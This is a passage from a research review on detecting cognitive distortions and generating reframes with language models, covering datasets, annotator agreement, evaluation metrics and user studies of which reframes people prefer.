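The paper concludes that fine-tuning works better than prompting, contrary to what Maddela and colleagues found. Fine-tuning did work better for ChatGLM, but people rated GPT-3.5 lower after fine-tuning, even though its overlap scores rose. Part of ChatGLM's gain may have come from learning the format. In the printed example, someone says they lose their temper every day and take it out on others. The prompted ChatGLM responded with advice about deep breathing and talking to friends. After fine-tuning, it wrote in the person's voice that they could try to become more stable. Both models date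 from 2023, and a current model would probably follow the format with less help.

The same example suggests that the team didn't fully avoid the problem they had identified, because losing one's temper every day is a behaviour and the sentence contains no obvious distortion.

A fine-tuned Chinese version of RoBERTa detected distortions with an F1 score of 0.822. Lin and colleagues did not test the reframes on people in distress and describe their work as far from any immediate application. Few comparable resources exist in other languages. *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025) lists datasets in Arabic, German and Korean, but researchers built these to detect or classify distortions, not to reframe them.

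### Thoughts that nobody holds

*Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, a 2022 study, found systematic differences between stories people invented and stories from their own lives. Sage and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may write distortions that are too explicit. If so, a model trained on them could fail on subtler ones.

*Automatic Detection and Classification of Cognitive Distortions in Mental Health Text* (Shickel, Siegel and colleagues, 2019) uses two sources of text. For the first, crowdworkers read descriptions of distortions and wrote about a time in their own lives when they had thought that way. The second consists of journals that college students wrote during online therapy, without such prompts. A simple classifier, trained and tested on each source separately, had an F1 score of 0.68 on the crowdworkers' texts and 0.45 on the journals. The journals were a much smaller dataset,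 which explains part of the gap. But training a model on the crowdworkers' texts first did not significantly improve its results on the journals.

In the crowdworkers' thoughts, the words that best identified a distortion often came from its name, such as "blame" for blaming and "unfair" for the fallacy of fairness, which suggests that some writers echoed their instructions. The journal entries had a less even mix of distortions. Filtering made up 33% of the labelled entries, mind reading 22% and labelling 0.3%, whereas PATTERNREFRAME has roughly a thousand thoughts for each distortion. The researchers kept only entries that most annotators agreed on, so they may have lost some of the rarer types. Students in therapy also wrote "cascades" of several distortions in one entry.

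In *Natural language processing for cognitive therapy*, Burger, Neerincx and Brinkman (2021) had 320 people record their thoughts about four scripted scenarios and one real event, then scored the thoughts for nine underlying beliefs, such as doubts about one's competence. Across the whole group, each belief appeared about as often in the scripted records as in the real ones. For individuals, the scripted records explained 43% of the variation in doubts about competence and 20% in worries about attachment, but 6% or less for the other beliefs. Imagined situations may therefore give roughly the right themes for a population but show little about a particular person.

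These participants imagined their own reactions, however, while PATTERNREFRAME's writers had to speak for somebody else. The persona also influences what the thought is about. In a 2022 study by the same team, *Using a conversational agent for thought recording as a cognitive therapy task*, people with mild symptoms of depression chose their own situations and wrote about relationships roughly three times as often as achievement. A persona, though, may include only hobbies and a favourite band. One PATTERNREFRAME persona is a night owl, and the thought written for it is that they will be mugged and murdered one night on the way to the park.

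Because of concerns like these, Sharma and colleagues collected 120 of their 300 situations and thoughts from visitors to a mental health screening website. Experts then wrote 600 reframes for the full set.

The main weakness of an invented thought is that nobody actually had it, so nobody can say from experience whether the reframe is believable. A real surfer would know whether the coach had ignored everyone at the try-outs, and could reject the reframe if he hadn't. In PATTERNREFRAME, only strangers could judge it. Maddela and colleagues acknowledge that their writers were paid, "as opposed to people genuinely engaging about situations that matter to them". They also warn that nobody has tested the material on learners, who might become more anxious or pick up a warped idea of what a useful reframe is. An obvious, invented example may be what a beginner needs to practise telling distortions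 apart, but the beginner would still learn the wrong lesson from the surf coach reframe.

Later researchers have used the thoughts as stand-ins for those of therapy clients. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CACTUS*, built 31,577 synthetic counselling dialogues on them. They justify this by saying that the thoughts "closely mirror those of actual clients" and that people with psychology backgrounds contributed. But Maddela and colleagues say the data reflect lay people's understanding, with spot checks by a clinical psychologist. *PSY-STEP* (2026) reports that the thoughts often mix the problem a client would describe with the automatic interpretation behind it, and uses a language model to separate the two. *Steering the Compass* (2026) uses GPT-4o to invent the events, feelings and behaviours that the original writers left out.

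These additions make the clients more detailed, but they don't include anything a real client said. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) compared the CACTUS dialogues with real CBT sessions and found that the CACTUS dialogues were fluent and well structured, but differed in how much emotions varied and how they developed over the session. GPT-4o wrote both sides of the CACTUS dialogues, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the invented thoughts.

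## Whether a model can name the distortion

Many systems identify the cognitive distortion before they write a reframe, because different distortions need different responses. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) includes a table of the best and the acceptable responses to each distortion. For example, the thought "Everyone in the office thinks I'm careless" is mind reading, so a useful reframe would be that the person doesn't know what their colleagues think. If a system misclassified the thought as all-or-nothing thinking, it might write "One mistake doesn't make me careless", which the person could accept while still believing that everyone in the office thinks they are.

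Finding a distortion where there is none can be worse. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) quotes a message from a young woman in Bangladesh who describes four years of physical and mental abuse in her marriage. The human label was overgeneralizing. GPT-4 chose all-or-nothing thinking and emotional reasoning (treating a feeling as proof). The quoted passage contains no obvious error of thinking, and a system that relied on either answer would try to reframe an account of abuse.

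Researchers distinguish detection, which means deciding whether a text contains any distortion, from classification, which means deciding which one. Lin and colleagues consider detection more useful in practice because it can trigger the remaining steps of restructuring in a conversation. But a system that chooses its response based on the type of distortion needs both.

### Two annotators and 730 messages

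Shreevastava and Foltz (2021), in *Detecting Cognitive Distortions from Patient-Therapist Interactions*, built the dataset behind much of this research, including the example from Bangladesh. They started from a public collection in which people describe their problems and licensed therapists reply. Annotators labelled only the patients' messages, marking each of 3,000 as either "no distortion" or one of ten types of distortion. They could add a second type if they found it too hard to say which was dominant. They marked 39.2% as undistorted.

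Two annotators both labelled about 730 of the messages and chose the same label for only 33.7%. Counting the secondary labels raised agreement to about 40%. On the simpler question of whether a message was distorted at all, they agreed 61% of the time.

These figures include agreement by chance. If each annotator labels about 60% of messages as distorted, they will agree on 52% of messages by chance, so the 61% agreement on detection corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.2. In 39% of messages, the annotators disagreed about whether there was a distortion at all. That is more than half of the 66% where their labels differed, so confusion between similar types can't be the main cause of the disagreement.

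The annotators discussed their differences until they reached a consensus, but roughly three quarters of the messages had only one annotator to begin with.

Shreevastava and Foltz trained several simple classifiers on the labels. The best had an F1 score of 0.79 for detecting a distortion, and none scored above 0.30 for classifying its type. Similar messages often had different labels. When the researchers gave each message the most common label among the messages closest to it in meaning, the label was correct at most 24% of the time. Individual words were also an unreliable guide. Messages labelled as should statements contained fewer auxiliary verbs than average, although "should" and "must" are auxiliary verbs. In one example, the writer compares themselves with busy people of the same age and concludes, "I am just wasting my time".

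The detection score is less impressive than it looks. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are distorted, with recall, the share of distorted messages that get flagged. In the public version of the dataset, 63.1% of messages contain a distortion. A program that flagged every message would have a precision of 0.631 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.631 × 1 / (0.631 + 1) = 0.77

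If the published scores are for the distorted messages, as is usual in detection, the best classifier of 2021 barely beat a program that labels every message as distorted.

### Diagnosis of Thought

In *Empowering Psychotherapy with Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and Wang (2023) tried to improve on this by having a model analyse a message before labelling it. They worked out the steps with psychotherapy professionals and called the method Diagnosis of Thought. The prompt defines the ten distortions, but the model gets no further training.

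One message in the paper comes from someone who has been very unhappy for no apparent reason. They feel empty, and alone despite having close friends. When they try to imagine their future, "all I see is one full of obstacles". GPT-4 analysed the message in three steps:

1. **Separate fact from interpretation.** GPT-4 listed the unhappiness and the friends as facts. It listed as thoughts that nothing can bring joy any more and that the future is full of obstacles.
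2. **Argue for and against the thoughts.** In their favour, the emptiness has lasted long enough to seem permanent. Against them, feelings change, the person does have friends, and a future with obstacles will also contain good events.
3. **Infer the underlying belief.** The prompt asks why the person reasons this way and what pattern of thinking lies underneath. GPT-4 answered with three distortions: emotional reasoning, mental filtering and fortune telling.

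The model then classifies the message as distorted or not and, if it is distorted, names the one or two dominant types. Chen and colleagues compared this prompt with asking for the labels directly and with a general request to reason step by step. The table shows average F1 scores over five runs.

| Model and prompt | Detection | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), direct | 0.735 | 0.192 |
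| ChatGPT, step by step | 0.771 | 0.202 |
| ChatGPT, Diagnosis of Thought | 0.812 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4, direct | 0.830 | 0.339 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 0.820 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4, Diagnosis of Thought | 0.828 | 0.346 |

ChatGPT gained nearly eight points in detection but only three in classification. Separating fact from interpretation produced most of the detection gain, raising the score to 0.796 without the other steps. It did not improve classification, where inferring the underlying belief helped most.

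GPT-4's results varied about as much between prompts as between runs, so the method mainly helped the weaker model. Chen and colleagues also warn that the dataset may have been in GPT-4's training data, because it was public.

Two psychotherapy professionals who rated analyses of 100 messages thought better of GPT-4's reasoning than its classification score would suggest. They judged its account of the underlying belief correct and comprehensive in 76.5% of cases and unreasonable in 5%. For ChatGPT, the figures were 50.5% and 22.5%. The F1 score measures agreement with the annotators' choice of distortion type, but the raters only had to decide whether the analysis they were shown was sound, and a message may well support several sound analyses.

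A later method, *ERD* (2024), has several models debate whether a message is distorted before another model judges. It raised specificity, the share of undistorted messages that a system correctly leaves alone, by more than 25%. This suggests that earlier methods labeled too many undistorted messages as distorted, an error that barely lowers F1 when most messages are distorted.

### One thought with three labels

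The thought about a future full of obstacles fits all three of GPT-4's labels by itself, and each label leads to a different reframe.

| Label | Error in the thought | Reframe that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune telling | Treats a forecast as a fact | "I don't know what the next few years will bring." |
| Mental filtering | Leaves out everything but the obstacles | "There will be obstacles, but I also have close friends." |
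| Emotional reasoning | Takes present sadness as evidence about the future | "Everything looks bleak while I feel this low, but that doesn't tell me how things will turn out." |

The second reframe would probably help least, since the writer has already mentioned the friends and still feels alone. The third seems the most promising, but only if the bleak view comes from the sadness. ChatGPT's analysis of the same message also raised the possibility of depression, which none of the ten labels covers.

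If two annotators recognize the same three distortions in a message and each picks one at random as dominant, they will agree a third of the time. If each names two of the three, they will always have at least one in common. So if the dataset were full of such messages, agreement should have risen sharply under Shreevastava and Foltz's looser rule, but it rose only from 34% to 40%. The second label was optional, however, so annotators may seldom have used it.

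### Different label sets and newer systems

Sage and colleagues hoped to compare performance across the 38 studies in their survey, but decided that pooled tables would suggest misleading trends. The datasets that label the type of distortion use between two and fifteen types. Some treat mind reading and fortune telling as a single type, "jumping to conclusions", so a model that confuses the two is marked wrong only in datasets that separate them. Some studies allow one label per text and others several. Studies also average their scores differently, and not all of them report the method.

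Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts propose a partial remedy, which is to correct each F1 score for chance. If a program guesses labels at random but in the right proportions, its expected weighted F1 is the sum of the squared proportions. For labels with shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, that gives

F1(chance) = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …

corrected score = (F1 − F1(chance)) / (1 − F1(chance))

With ten equally common distortions, chance is 0.10. If "no distortion" counts as an eleventh label and covers 37% of texts, chance rises to about 0.18. ChatGPT scored 0.223 with Diagnosis of Thought, which is about twice 0.10 but close to 0.18, and *ERD* describes that method's classification as close to random guessing. Correcting for chance makes such differences visible, but it can't reconcile datasets that define the distortions differently.

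Newer systems have made modest progress on the 2021 dataset. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection*, start from the fact that one message can contain several distortions. GPT-4 first divides the message into emotion, logic and behaviour. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then each propose distortions, with the passage that shows each one and a score for its prominence. A message gets almost nine proposals on average. A small network learns how much weight to give each proposal and chooses a single distortion type for the message. This is multiple-instance learning, in which a model trains on groups of items that have a label for the whole group but none for the individual items.

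The system had an F1 score of 0.394 on the English data, while the three language models, prompted directly, scored between 0.318 and 0.348. None of them had to detect whether a message was distorted, because the team used only messages that the annotators had marked as distorted. Scores by distortion type ranged from 0.61 for mind reading to 0.16 for emotional reasoning and for all-or-nothing thinking. Emotional reasoning made up 21.5% of the language models' proposals but only 8.4% of the human labels, so the models seem to apply the term far more broadly than the annotators did.

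On Korean counselling texts the system reached 0.505. Pairs of psychologists had checked the existing labels on these texts, and the team had removed every text the psychologists disagreed about, almost 10% of the total. The higher score is probably due partly to the cleaner labels and partly to the style of the texts, which are shorter and more direct. Dropping the disputed texts also removed the ambiguous cases that a system would have to handle in use.

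A much simpler program did about as well on the English data. Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025), in *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts*, matched messages against weighted lists of words and word pairs and scored 0.38. Qwen 2.5, a small open language model, scored 0.37 and took about 4,000 times as long. Kolonin and Arinicheva suggest that 0.38 is close to the highest score possible with these labels. Their edited lists score 0.58, but these began as lists built using some of the test messages.

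The low agreement between annotators makes high scores unlikely, though it doesn't set a strict limit, since a model can match each annotator more often than they match each other. Language models have improved greatly since these tests, but a stronger model would still be scored against the same labels.

Detection depends heavily on who is writing. In *Signs of Struggle*, Kuber, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained a multilingual model on the English messages. It scored 0.74 on English messages from adults and 0.73 on the same messages machine-translated into Dutch, so the change of language made little difference. On posts that Dutch children and teenagers had written for a helpline's forum, it scored 0.54, about the same as random guessing. Having a language model rewrite the English messages in the style of a Dutch teenager didn't help. The score recovered to 0.73 only when the team added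 labelled forum posts to the training data and trained the model to ignore differences between the two sources.

A model can detect distorted thinking but fail to identify its type. Anikejeva and Sirts (2026), in *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders*, trained a model on the 2021 dataset. On new messages, its F1 score was 0.75 for detection but at most 0.08 for types. The type score counts rare types as much as common ones and allows several labels per message, so it isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 0.394. The model flagged 3.1% of Reddit posts about everyday subjects as distorted, while a list of typical phrases flagged 29.8%. Both methods found more distortions among users who reported a mental health diagnosis, so they may be good enough to compare large groups, but their estimates of how common distorted thinking is differ widely.

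### Poor labels or missing context

The annotators may disagree because the labels are poorly defined. Shreevastava and Foltz point out that psychologists sometimes merge distortions that others keep apart. Even the examples that come with the dataset's definitions fit more than one type. In the example for magnification, a student hears that a professor has corrected their paper and concludes that they will "probably fail the class", which is also fortune telling. Kolonin and Arinicheva found the sentence "I couldn't handle the workload, I'm bad at my job" twice in a partly synthetic dataset, marked once as overgeneralizing and once as labelling, so a model couldn't learn from those two entries which label an annotator would choose.

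If this is the main problem, clearer definitions should help. In the 2026 study with the table of responses, each text could have several labels, and the kappa was 0.73. Kuber and colleagues' two annotators started with a kappa of 0.52 for detection on 100 forum posts and reached 0.88 after discussing their disagreements. But the 0.88 is for the same posts, so it doesn't show that they would have agreed on new ones.

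The other explanation is that the text doesn't contain enough information to name the distortion. After their experts disagreed, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts looked at the disputed messages and found that many describe events and feelings without stating a thought. A therapist would ask what the person was thinking before naming a distortion. Shreevastava and Foltz's annotators couldn't ask, or check whether the patient's account was accurate. If someone writes that their colleagues dislike them, that could be mind reading or a correct observation. The teenagers' posts are even harder to label because they give less background than the adults' messages.

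Earlier conversation can supply some of the missing context. In *Identifying Distorted Thinking in Patient-Therapist Text Message Exchanges*, by Lybarger, Tauscher and colleagues, including the preceding messages raised the F1 score for detection from 0.68 to 0.73, according to Sage and colleagues. But more text isn't always better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers other kinds of labelling, found that people disagreed more about longer texts. The messages in the 2021 dataset already average 167 tokens, or well over a hundred words, but they don't include an answer to the question a therapist would ask next.

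The two explanations probably account for different kinds of disagreement. Clearer boundaries between types would reduce disagreement about which distortion a message contains. They would do little for the 39% of messages where annotators disagreed about whether there was a distortion at all. Missing context seems the more likely cause there. To test this directly, annotators could label the same messages before and after the writers answered a therapist's questions. If agreement stayed low, the definitions would be the cause.

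### Labels that a model gives every time

Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts tried to get better labels by having GPT-4 and GPT-4o label each message in the 2021 dataset five times under each of several settings. They kept only labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs. GPT-4's highest agreement between runs was a kappa of 0.78. For GPT-4o, with more randomness in its answers, kappa was only 0.52 to 0.54.

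They then trained a smaller model to classify messages, once on GPT-4's labels and once on the human ones. It scored 0.559 with GPT-4's labels and 0.384 with the human labels, or 0.438 and 0.257 after correction for chance. But they tested each version on labels from the same source as its training data. The scores therefore show that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict, which would also be true if GPT-4 made the same mistakes every time.

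Three experts with training in psychology reviewed 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the human labels differed, without knowing which label came from GPT-4. Their choices split almost evenly between the two. They also disagreed with one another (kappa = 0.20), and one of them rejected both labels in 45% of cases. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts call the result inconclusive. They argue that labels must be consistent before anyone can judge whether they are correct. That is reasonable, but consistent labels can still be wrong, as many would be if a program labeled every message "personalization".

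In the paper's own example, a mother writes that her five-year-old daughter hears voices and has asked to see a doctor. Asked for the dominant distortion, GPT-4 answered personalization in all ten runs, sometimes with a second label, while GPT-4o answered "no distortion" in all ten. Each model was consistent about whether the message was distorted, but at least one of them was wrong.

Comparing labels from different models is a harder test than running one model several times. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a study of a different labelling task, found that models from different companies disagreed much more than models from the same company. The majority answer was also less accurate when the models disagreed. A system could use disagreement as a warning that a label is doubtful. Agreement would be weaker evidence that a label is correct, because models trained on similar text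 may share errors.

A system can also leave the choice to the user. Shreevastava and Foltz write that Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, outlined several distortions and let users identify the one that applied to them. Users can choose wrongly too, especially when they are distressed. But the person who sees only obstacles ahead can tell better than any annotator whether they are thinking of something definite, such as a debt or an illness, or just feel that way today.

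## Which reframes people prefer

Strangers judged nearly all the reframes in the earlier datasets. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues instead asked people who were struggling with a negative thought to choose among several reframes of it. To learn what makes one reframe more appealing than another, they defined seven attributes, found ways to measure them, and built a generator that could raise or lower one attribute at a time.

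### Seven attributes of a reframe

The researchers drew the attributes from common therapy practice, with help from mental health experts. The examples below all respond to the thought "I'll never become a successful programmer," from the person who lost a hackathon (a programming contest).

| Attribute | A reframe with more of it | A reframe with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing distortions | "I don't know what the future will bring" | "I will surely become a successful programmer" |
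| Rationality | "Just losing one hackathon doesn't define my failure" | Any reframe based on unrealistic assumptions |
| Positivity | "I'm going to win every hackathon from now on" | "I may or may not succeed, but I'll keep trying" |
| Empathy | "It is okay to feel disappointed for not winning the hackathon" | Any reframe that ignores the person's feelings |
| Actionability | "I can continue to practice and participate in hackathons" | "I may or may not become a successful programmer" |
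| Specificity | "One hackathon doesn't define my failure as a programmer" | "I'm going to succeed" |
| Readability | "I'll do well in the future" | "I'm resolute in my ambition to succeed" |

Sharma and colleagues expected extremely positive reframes to leave people disappointed. They also thought a generic reframe might suit a recurring thought, because such thoughts often stem from a belief the person holds across many situations.

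The attributes also overlap. "I'm going to succeed" is the example of a generic reframe, but it is very positive too, and it replaces one prediction with another. If people dislike a reframe like that, it's hard to tell which of these qualities is the reason.

### How the team measured the attributes

Fifteen mental health practitioners and clinical psychology graduate students wrote the 600 expert reframes. Each received 20 pairs of a situation and a thought, taken from visitors to the website where the field study later took place and from Burger and colleagues' thought records. They wrote two reframes for each pair, marked the distortions that each reframe addressed, and judged which of the two was more rational, more positive, and so on for the other attributes.

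This work gave the team examples for the generator and judgements for testing the automatic measures. The whole dataset consists of 20 pairs from each of 15 experts, so each thought apparently went to only one expert. The data therefore can't show how often experts would agree on which reframe is more empathic or more rational.

| Attribute | Automatic measure | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
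| Addressing distortions | GPT-3, fine-tuned on the experts' labels | 0.68 |
| Actionability | Whether there is an action, plus how coherent the next steps are | 0.65 |
| Empathy | A classifier with a scale from 0 to 6, adapted with 300 reframes that one author labelled | 0.58 |
| Positivity | A sentiment classifier trained on tweets | 0.55 |
| Rationality | The strength of the arguments for and against the reframe | 0.45 |
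| Specificity | Similarity between the reframe and the situation and thought | 0.43 |
| Readability | A formula based on the length of words and sentences | 0.33 |

The rationality score is the most elaborate. GPT-3 (the team used text-davinci-003 throughout) receives the situation, the thought and the reframe *R*, followed by the words "This reframed thought is". The team records how probable the model considers "sound" and "flawed" as the next word. GPT-3 then writes three explanations of why the reframe might be sound and three of why it might be flawed. Each explanation gets a score in the same way, with further explanations for and against it, to a depth of three. The reasoning strength of the reframe is

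RS(*R*) = *P*(sound) × average RS(supporting explanations) − *P*(flawed) × average RS(refuting explanations)

For the reframe "Just losing one hackathon doesn't define my failure", GPT-3 might give "sound" a probability of 0.7 and "flawed" 0.2. A supporting explanation might be that good programmers often lose contests, and a refuting one that losing can reveal a lack of skill. If the supporting explanations average 0.6 and the refuting ones 0.3, the reframe's score is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. A reframe scores well only if the arguments for it are well supported.

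This resembles the step in therapy where the client lists evidence for and against a thought, except that GPT-3 makes up the evidence. Its input doesn't include how the person did in earlier hackathons.

The actionability score has two parts:

actionability(*R*) = contains_action(*R*) + next_action_coherence(*R*)

The first part is 1 if GPT-3, given ten examples, finds a concrete action in the reframe, and 0 otherwise. For the second part, GPT-3 suggests five things the person could do next, and RoBERTa converts each suggestion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The coherence score is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors, which is near 1 when the vectors point in almost the same direction.

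The reasoning is that a clear reframe should lead to more similar next steps than a vague one. After "I can continue to practice and participate in hackathons", all five suggestions would probably involve practising or entering contests. After "I may or may not become a successful programmer", one suggestion might be to take a course and another to consider a different career. Because coherence can't exceed 1, a reframe with a concrete action will normally outscore one without.

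Specificity is the cosine similarity between the reframe and the combined situation and thought. This measure gives generic reframes low scores, but a reframe that just repeated the negative thought would score very high.

Readability is the Coleman–Liau index, which roughly corresponds to a US school grade:

0.0588 × letters per 100 words − 0.296 × sentences per 100 words − 15.8

By this formula, "I'll do well in the future" scores about −1 and "I'm resolute in my ambition to succeed" about 6. The index was meant for longer passages. In a single sentence, one long word can move the score by a grade or more, which may be why the index had the weakest correlation with the experts' judgements.

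The highest of the seven correlations is 0.68, so even that measure accounts for less than half of the variation in those judgements. The specificity measure accounts for about 18%. Any result that relies on these scores is therefore approximate.

### A generator with adjustable attributes

GPT-3 often wrote poor reframes when the team gave it the same examples for every thought and those examples didn't cover the problem, such as the racing thoughts of someone with anxiety. So the generator retrieves the five most similar cases for each thought. It ranks cases by multiplying the cosine similarity of the situations by that of the thoughts.

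Multiplying the two similarities favours cases where both the situation and the thought match. A case with 0.7 for each gets 0.49, while one with a nearly identical situation (0.9) but a very different thought (0.4) gets 0.36. The case of someone else who lost a contest but thought "the judges cheated" would be of little help in answering "I'll never become a successful programmer".

To change one attribute of a reframe, the team used the experts' comparisons. For example, if an expert had judged one reframe of a thought more actionable than the other, the team used the pair to show how to make a reframe more actionable. Given five such pairs in the prompt, GPT-3 made a new reframe more actionable, or less actionable if the pairs were reversed. For distortions, the team used two sets of examples, one of reframes that addressed a distortion and one of reframes that didn't.

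Three mental health practitioners then rated reframes from this generator and five other systems on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | BLEU | Relatability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the five most similar cases | 27.8 | 3.10 | 4.11 |
| GPT-3 with five random cases | 25.0 | 2.97 | 3.98 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 24.9 | 2.51 | 3.30 |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 22.5 | 2.49 | 3.21 |
| Expert reframe of the most similar case | 21.6 | 2.58 | 3.14 |
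| Positive-reframing BART | 24.4 | 2.67 | 2.40 |

Retrieving similar cases raised helpfulness by only 0.13, which could be chance with three raters. The difference between models was much bigger. Even with random examples, GPT-3 scored 0.68 higher than T5, which the team had trained on the experts' reframes and 10,000 more that GPT-3 had generated.

The model that Ziems and colleagues trained on tweets ranked last for helpfulness by a wide margin. Practitioners found it less helpful than a reframe an expert had written for somebody else's problem. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap, was almost the same as that of GPT-3 with random cases, so the metric did not reflect the difference in helpfulness.

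Sharma and colleagues suggest that positivity alone may not make a reframe relatable or helpful. That may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. BART was a smaller model trained for a different task, and its rewrites often barely changed the original. The practitioners may have objected more to how little the rewrites changed than to how positive they were. They also found BART's reframes more relatable than those of T5 or DialoGPT.

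### What people chose for their own thoughts

The field study offers much better evidence. For a month, visitors to the website of Mental Health America, a US organization that offers online screening for mental illness, could try the generator, and 2,067 of them took part. They were unpaid adults. Each wrote down a thought that was troubling them and the situation behind it, then picked the distortions that seemed to apply from a model's suggestions. (The team later developed the exercise into a five-step tool.)

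Participants in the main experiment saw several reframes in random order and chose the one they found most relatable, helpful and memorable. The generator first wrote one reframe. The system then picked an attribute at random and produced two more versions, one with more of that attribute and one with less.

- **Empathy:** people chose the more empathic version 39.7% of the time and the less empathic one 25.5% of the time.
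- **Specificity:** they chose the more specific version 39.2% of the time and the less specific one 27.4% of the time.
- **Positivity:** they chose the more positive version 29.6% of the time and the less positive one 38.3% of the time.

All three differences are far too large to be chance. People also preferred reframes of medium readability to very simple or very complex ones.

The design is strong because the competing reframes were of the same person's thought and the attribute was chosen at random, so differences between people or problems can't explain the results. The participants were also thinking about something that mattered to them.

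The effects are moderate, however. The most positive version still got almost 30% of the choices, compared with the third it would have received if people had picked at random among the three versions. The less positive version wasn't gloomy either, because GPT-3 was adjusting a reframe that was probably already hopeful. The result suggests that making a hopeful reframe more cheerful tends to make it less appealing, but it doesn't show that people want reframes without hope.

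Sharma and colleagues think someone who is already upset may find it difficult to adopt a very positive thought. GPT-3 may instead have made reframes more positive by making them vaguer, and people may have rejected the vagueness. The team deliberately varied one attribute but did not hold the other six constant.

### Ratings of one reframe at a time

Choosing among three reframes shows which is best, but all three may be useless. Other participants therefore saw only one reframe and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was relatable, helpful and memorable. The team compared reframes in the top quarter for each attribute with those in the bottom quarter. These were the significant differences:

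| Rating | Attribute | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatability | Rationality | 3.53 | 3.91 |
| Helpfulness | Addressing distortions (no or yes) | 3.19 | 3.39 |
| Helpfulness | Actionability | 3.20 | 3.41 |
| Helpfulness | Specificity | 3.12 | 3.42 |
| Memorability | Actionability | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| Memorability | Specificity | 3.48 | 3.70 |

Empathy had the largest effect on which reframe people chose, but the study found no significant link between empathy and any of the three ratings. Perhaps an empathic reframe is pleasant to read without being more useful. The ratings are also a less sensitive test than the choices, because they compare different people with different problems.

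For the same reason, the ratings can't show what caused the differences. A model can suggest a concrete action to someone worried about an exam, and that person may be easier to help than someone who is grieving. If so, actionable reframes would get better ratings even if the suggested action made no difference. Seven attributes and three ratings also make 21 comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance.

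Participants' helpfulness scores in the table are only slightly above 3, the midpoint of the scale. The practitioners gave the generator 4.11 for helpfulness but only 3.10 for relatability, while participants found the reframes easier to relate to than to benefit from. The two groups rated different reframes and answered somewhat different questions, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on experts to predict how helpful a reframe will seem to the person who needs it.

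Participants could also flag reframes as inappropriate, and they flagged 32 of 5,760 (0.56%). The team judged that 19 of these were generic, eight may not have been relatable, and five made wrong assumptions about the person's situation. None was harmful. A filter had already removed any output with phrases related to suicide or self-harm. The flags probably undercount the weaker reframes, since a person who sees a bland one can choose another instead of flagging it.

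The study measured no clinical outcomes, either on the day or later. A person could choose the most empathic of three reframes, rate it 4 for helpfulness, and feel no better. The memorability ratings are also guesses, because nobody checked whether people remembered the reframe when the thought returned. The participants were English speakers who had sought out a mental health website and agreed to try an AI tool, so other people's preferences may differ.

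### Newer models and other cultures

The closest retest in another culture separates the effects of empathy from those of questioning a negative thought. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, randomly assigned 389 Chinese adults, most of them students, to one of four kinds of feedback. Each participant read about an everyday setback, such as an unanswered message, and a negative thought about it. They rated how believable the thought was and how bad they felt, read one piece of feedback, rated both again, and then wrote a balanced thought of their own.

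DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, drafted the feedback, and the researchers selected and edited it. The four versions gave neutral information, showed empathy, prompted the reader to test the evidence, or showed empathy and then turned to the evidence. The last three all lowered belief in the thought more than neutral information did, and the combined version lowered it most. Empathy relieved bad feelings more than evidence-testing did, but evidence-testing led people to write better reframes.

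This fits the puzzling 2023 results. If empathy soothes people without changing their minds much, they might well choose an empathic reframe but not rate it as more helpful. However, evidence-testing had an advantage in the written reframes partly because participants scored well for separating facts from inferences and offering another explanation, which the evidence-testing feedback had just prompted them to do. The thoughts also came from a script, so participants had less reason to cling to them than the visitors to Mental Health America had.

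How people respond to empathy may also depend on who expresses it. In the 2023 study, the reframe was something people could tell themselves, so "It is okay to feel disappointed" was a form of self-compassion. When a chatbot offers sympathy, people may doubt that it understands disappointment. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) had 100 employees of a US technology company work through a stressful situation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot asked questions and let participants come up with the reframe themselves. Participants had mixed reactions to its empathy but valued being able to identify concrete next steps.

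That agrees with the 2023 ratings for actionability. Participants in *Rewriting the Self*, which also used GPT-4o, welcomed concrete suggestions but rejected those that sounded like orders, and were frustrated by suggestions that their circumstances ruled out.

Replies from current models usually sound empathetic. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, analysed replies to people seeking support on Reddit. GPT-4o paraphrased the person's post in 99% of its replies and validated their feelings in 96%. Across three slightly older models, about nine in ten replies contained the same opening sequence of restating the problem, validating the person's feelings and moving on to advice or information. Only 61% of human-written replies fitted that pattern.

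Such replies would probably do well on the 2023 measure of specificity, because a paraphrase closely resembles the original text. But telling someone who lost a hackathon that they lost and feel disappointed doesn't give them a new way to see it. People who use a tool every week may also notice that its replies follow a formula, and a study of single sessions wouldn't show this.

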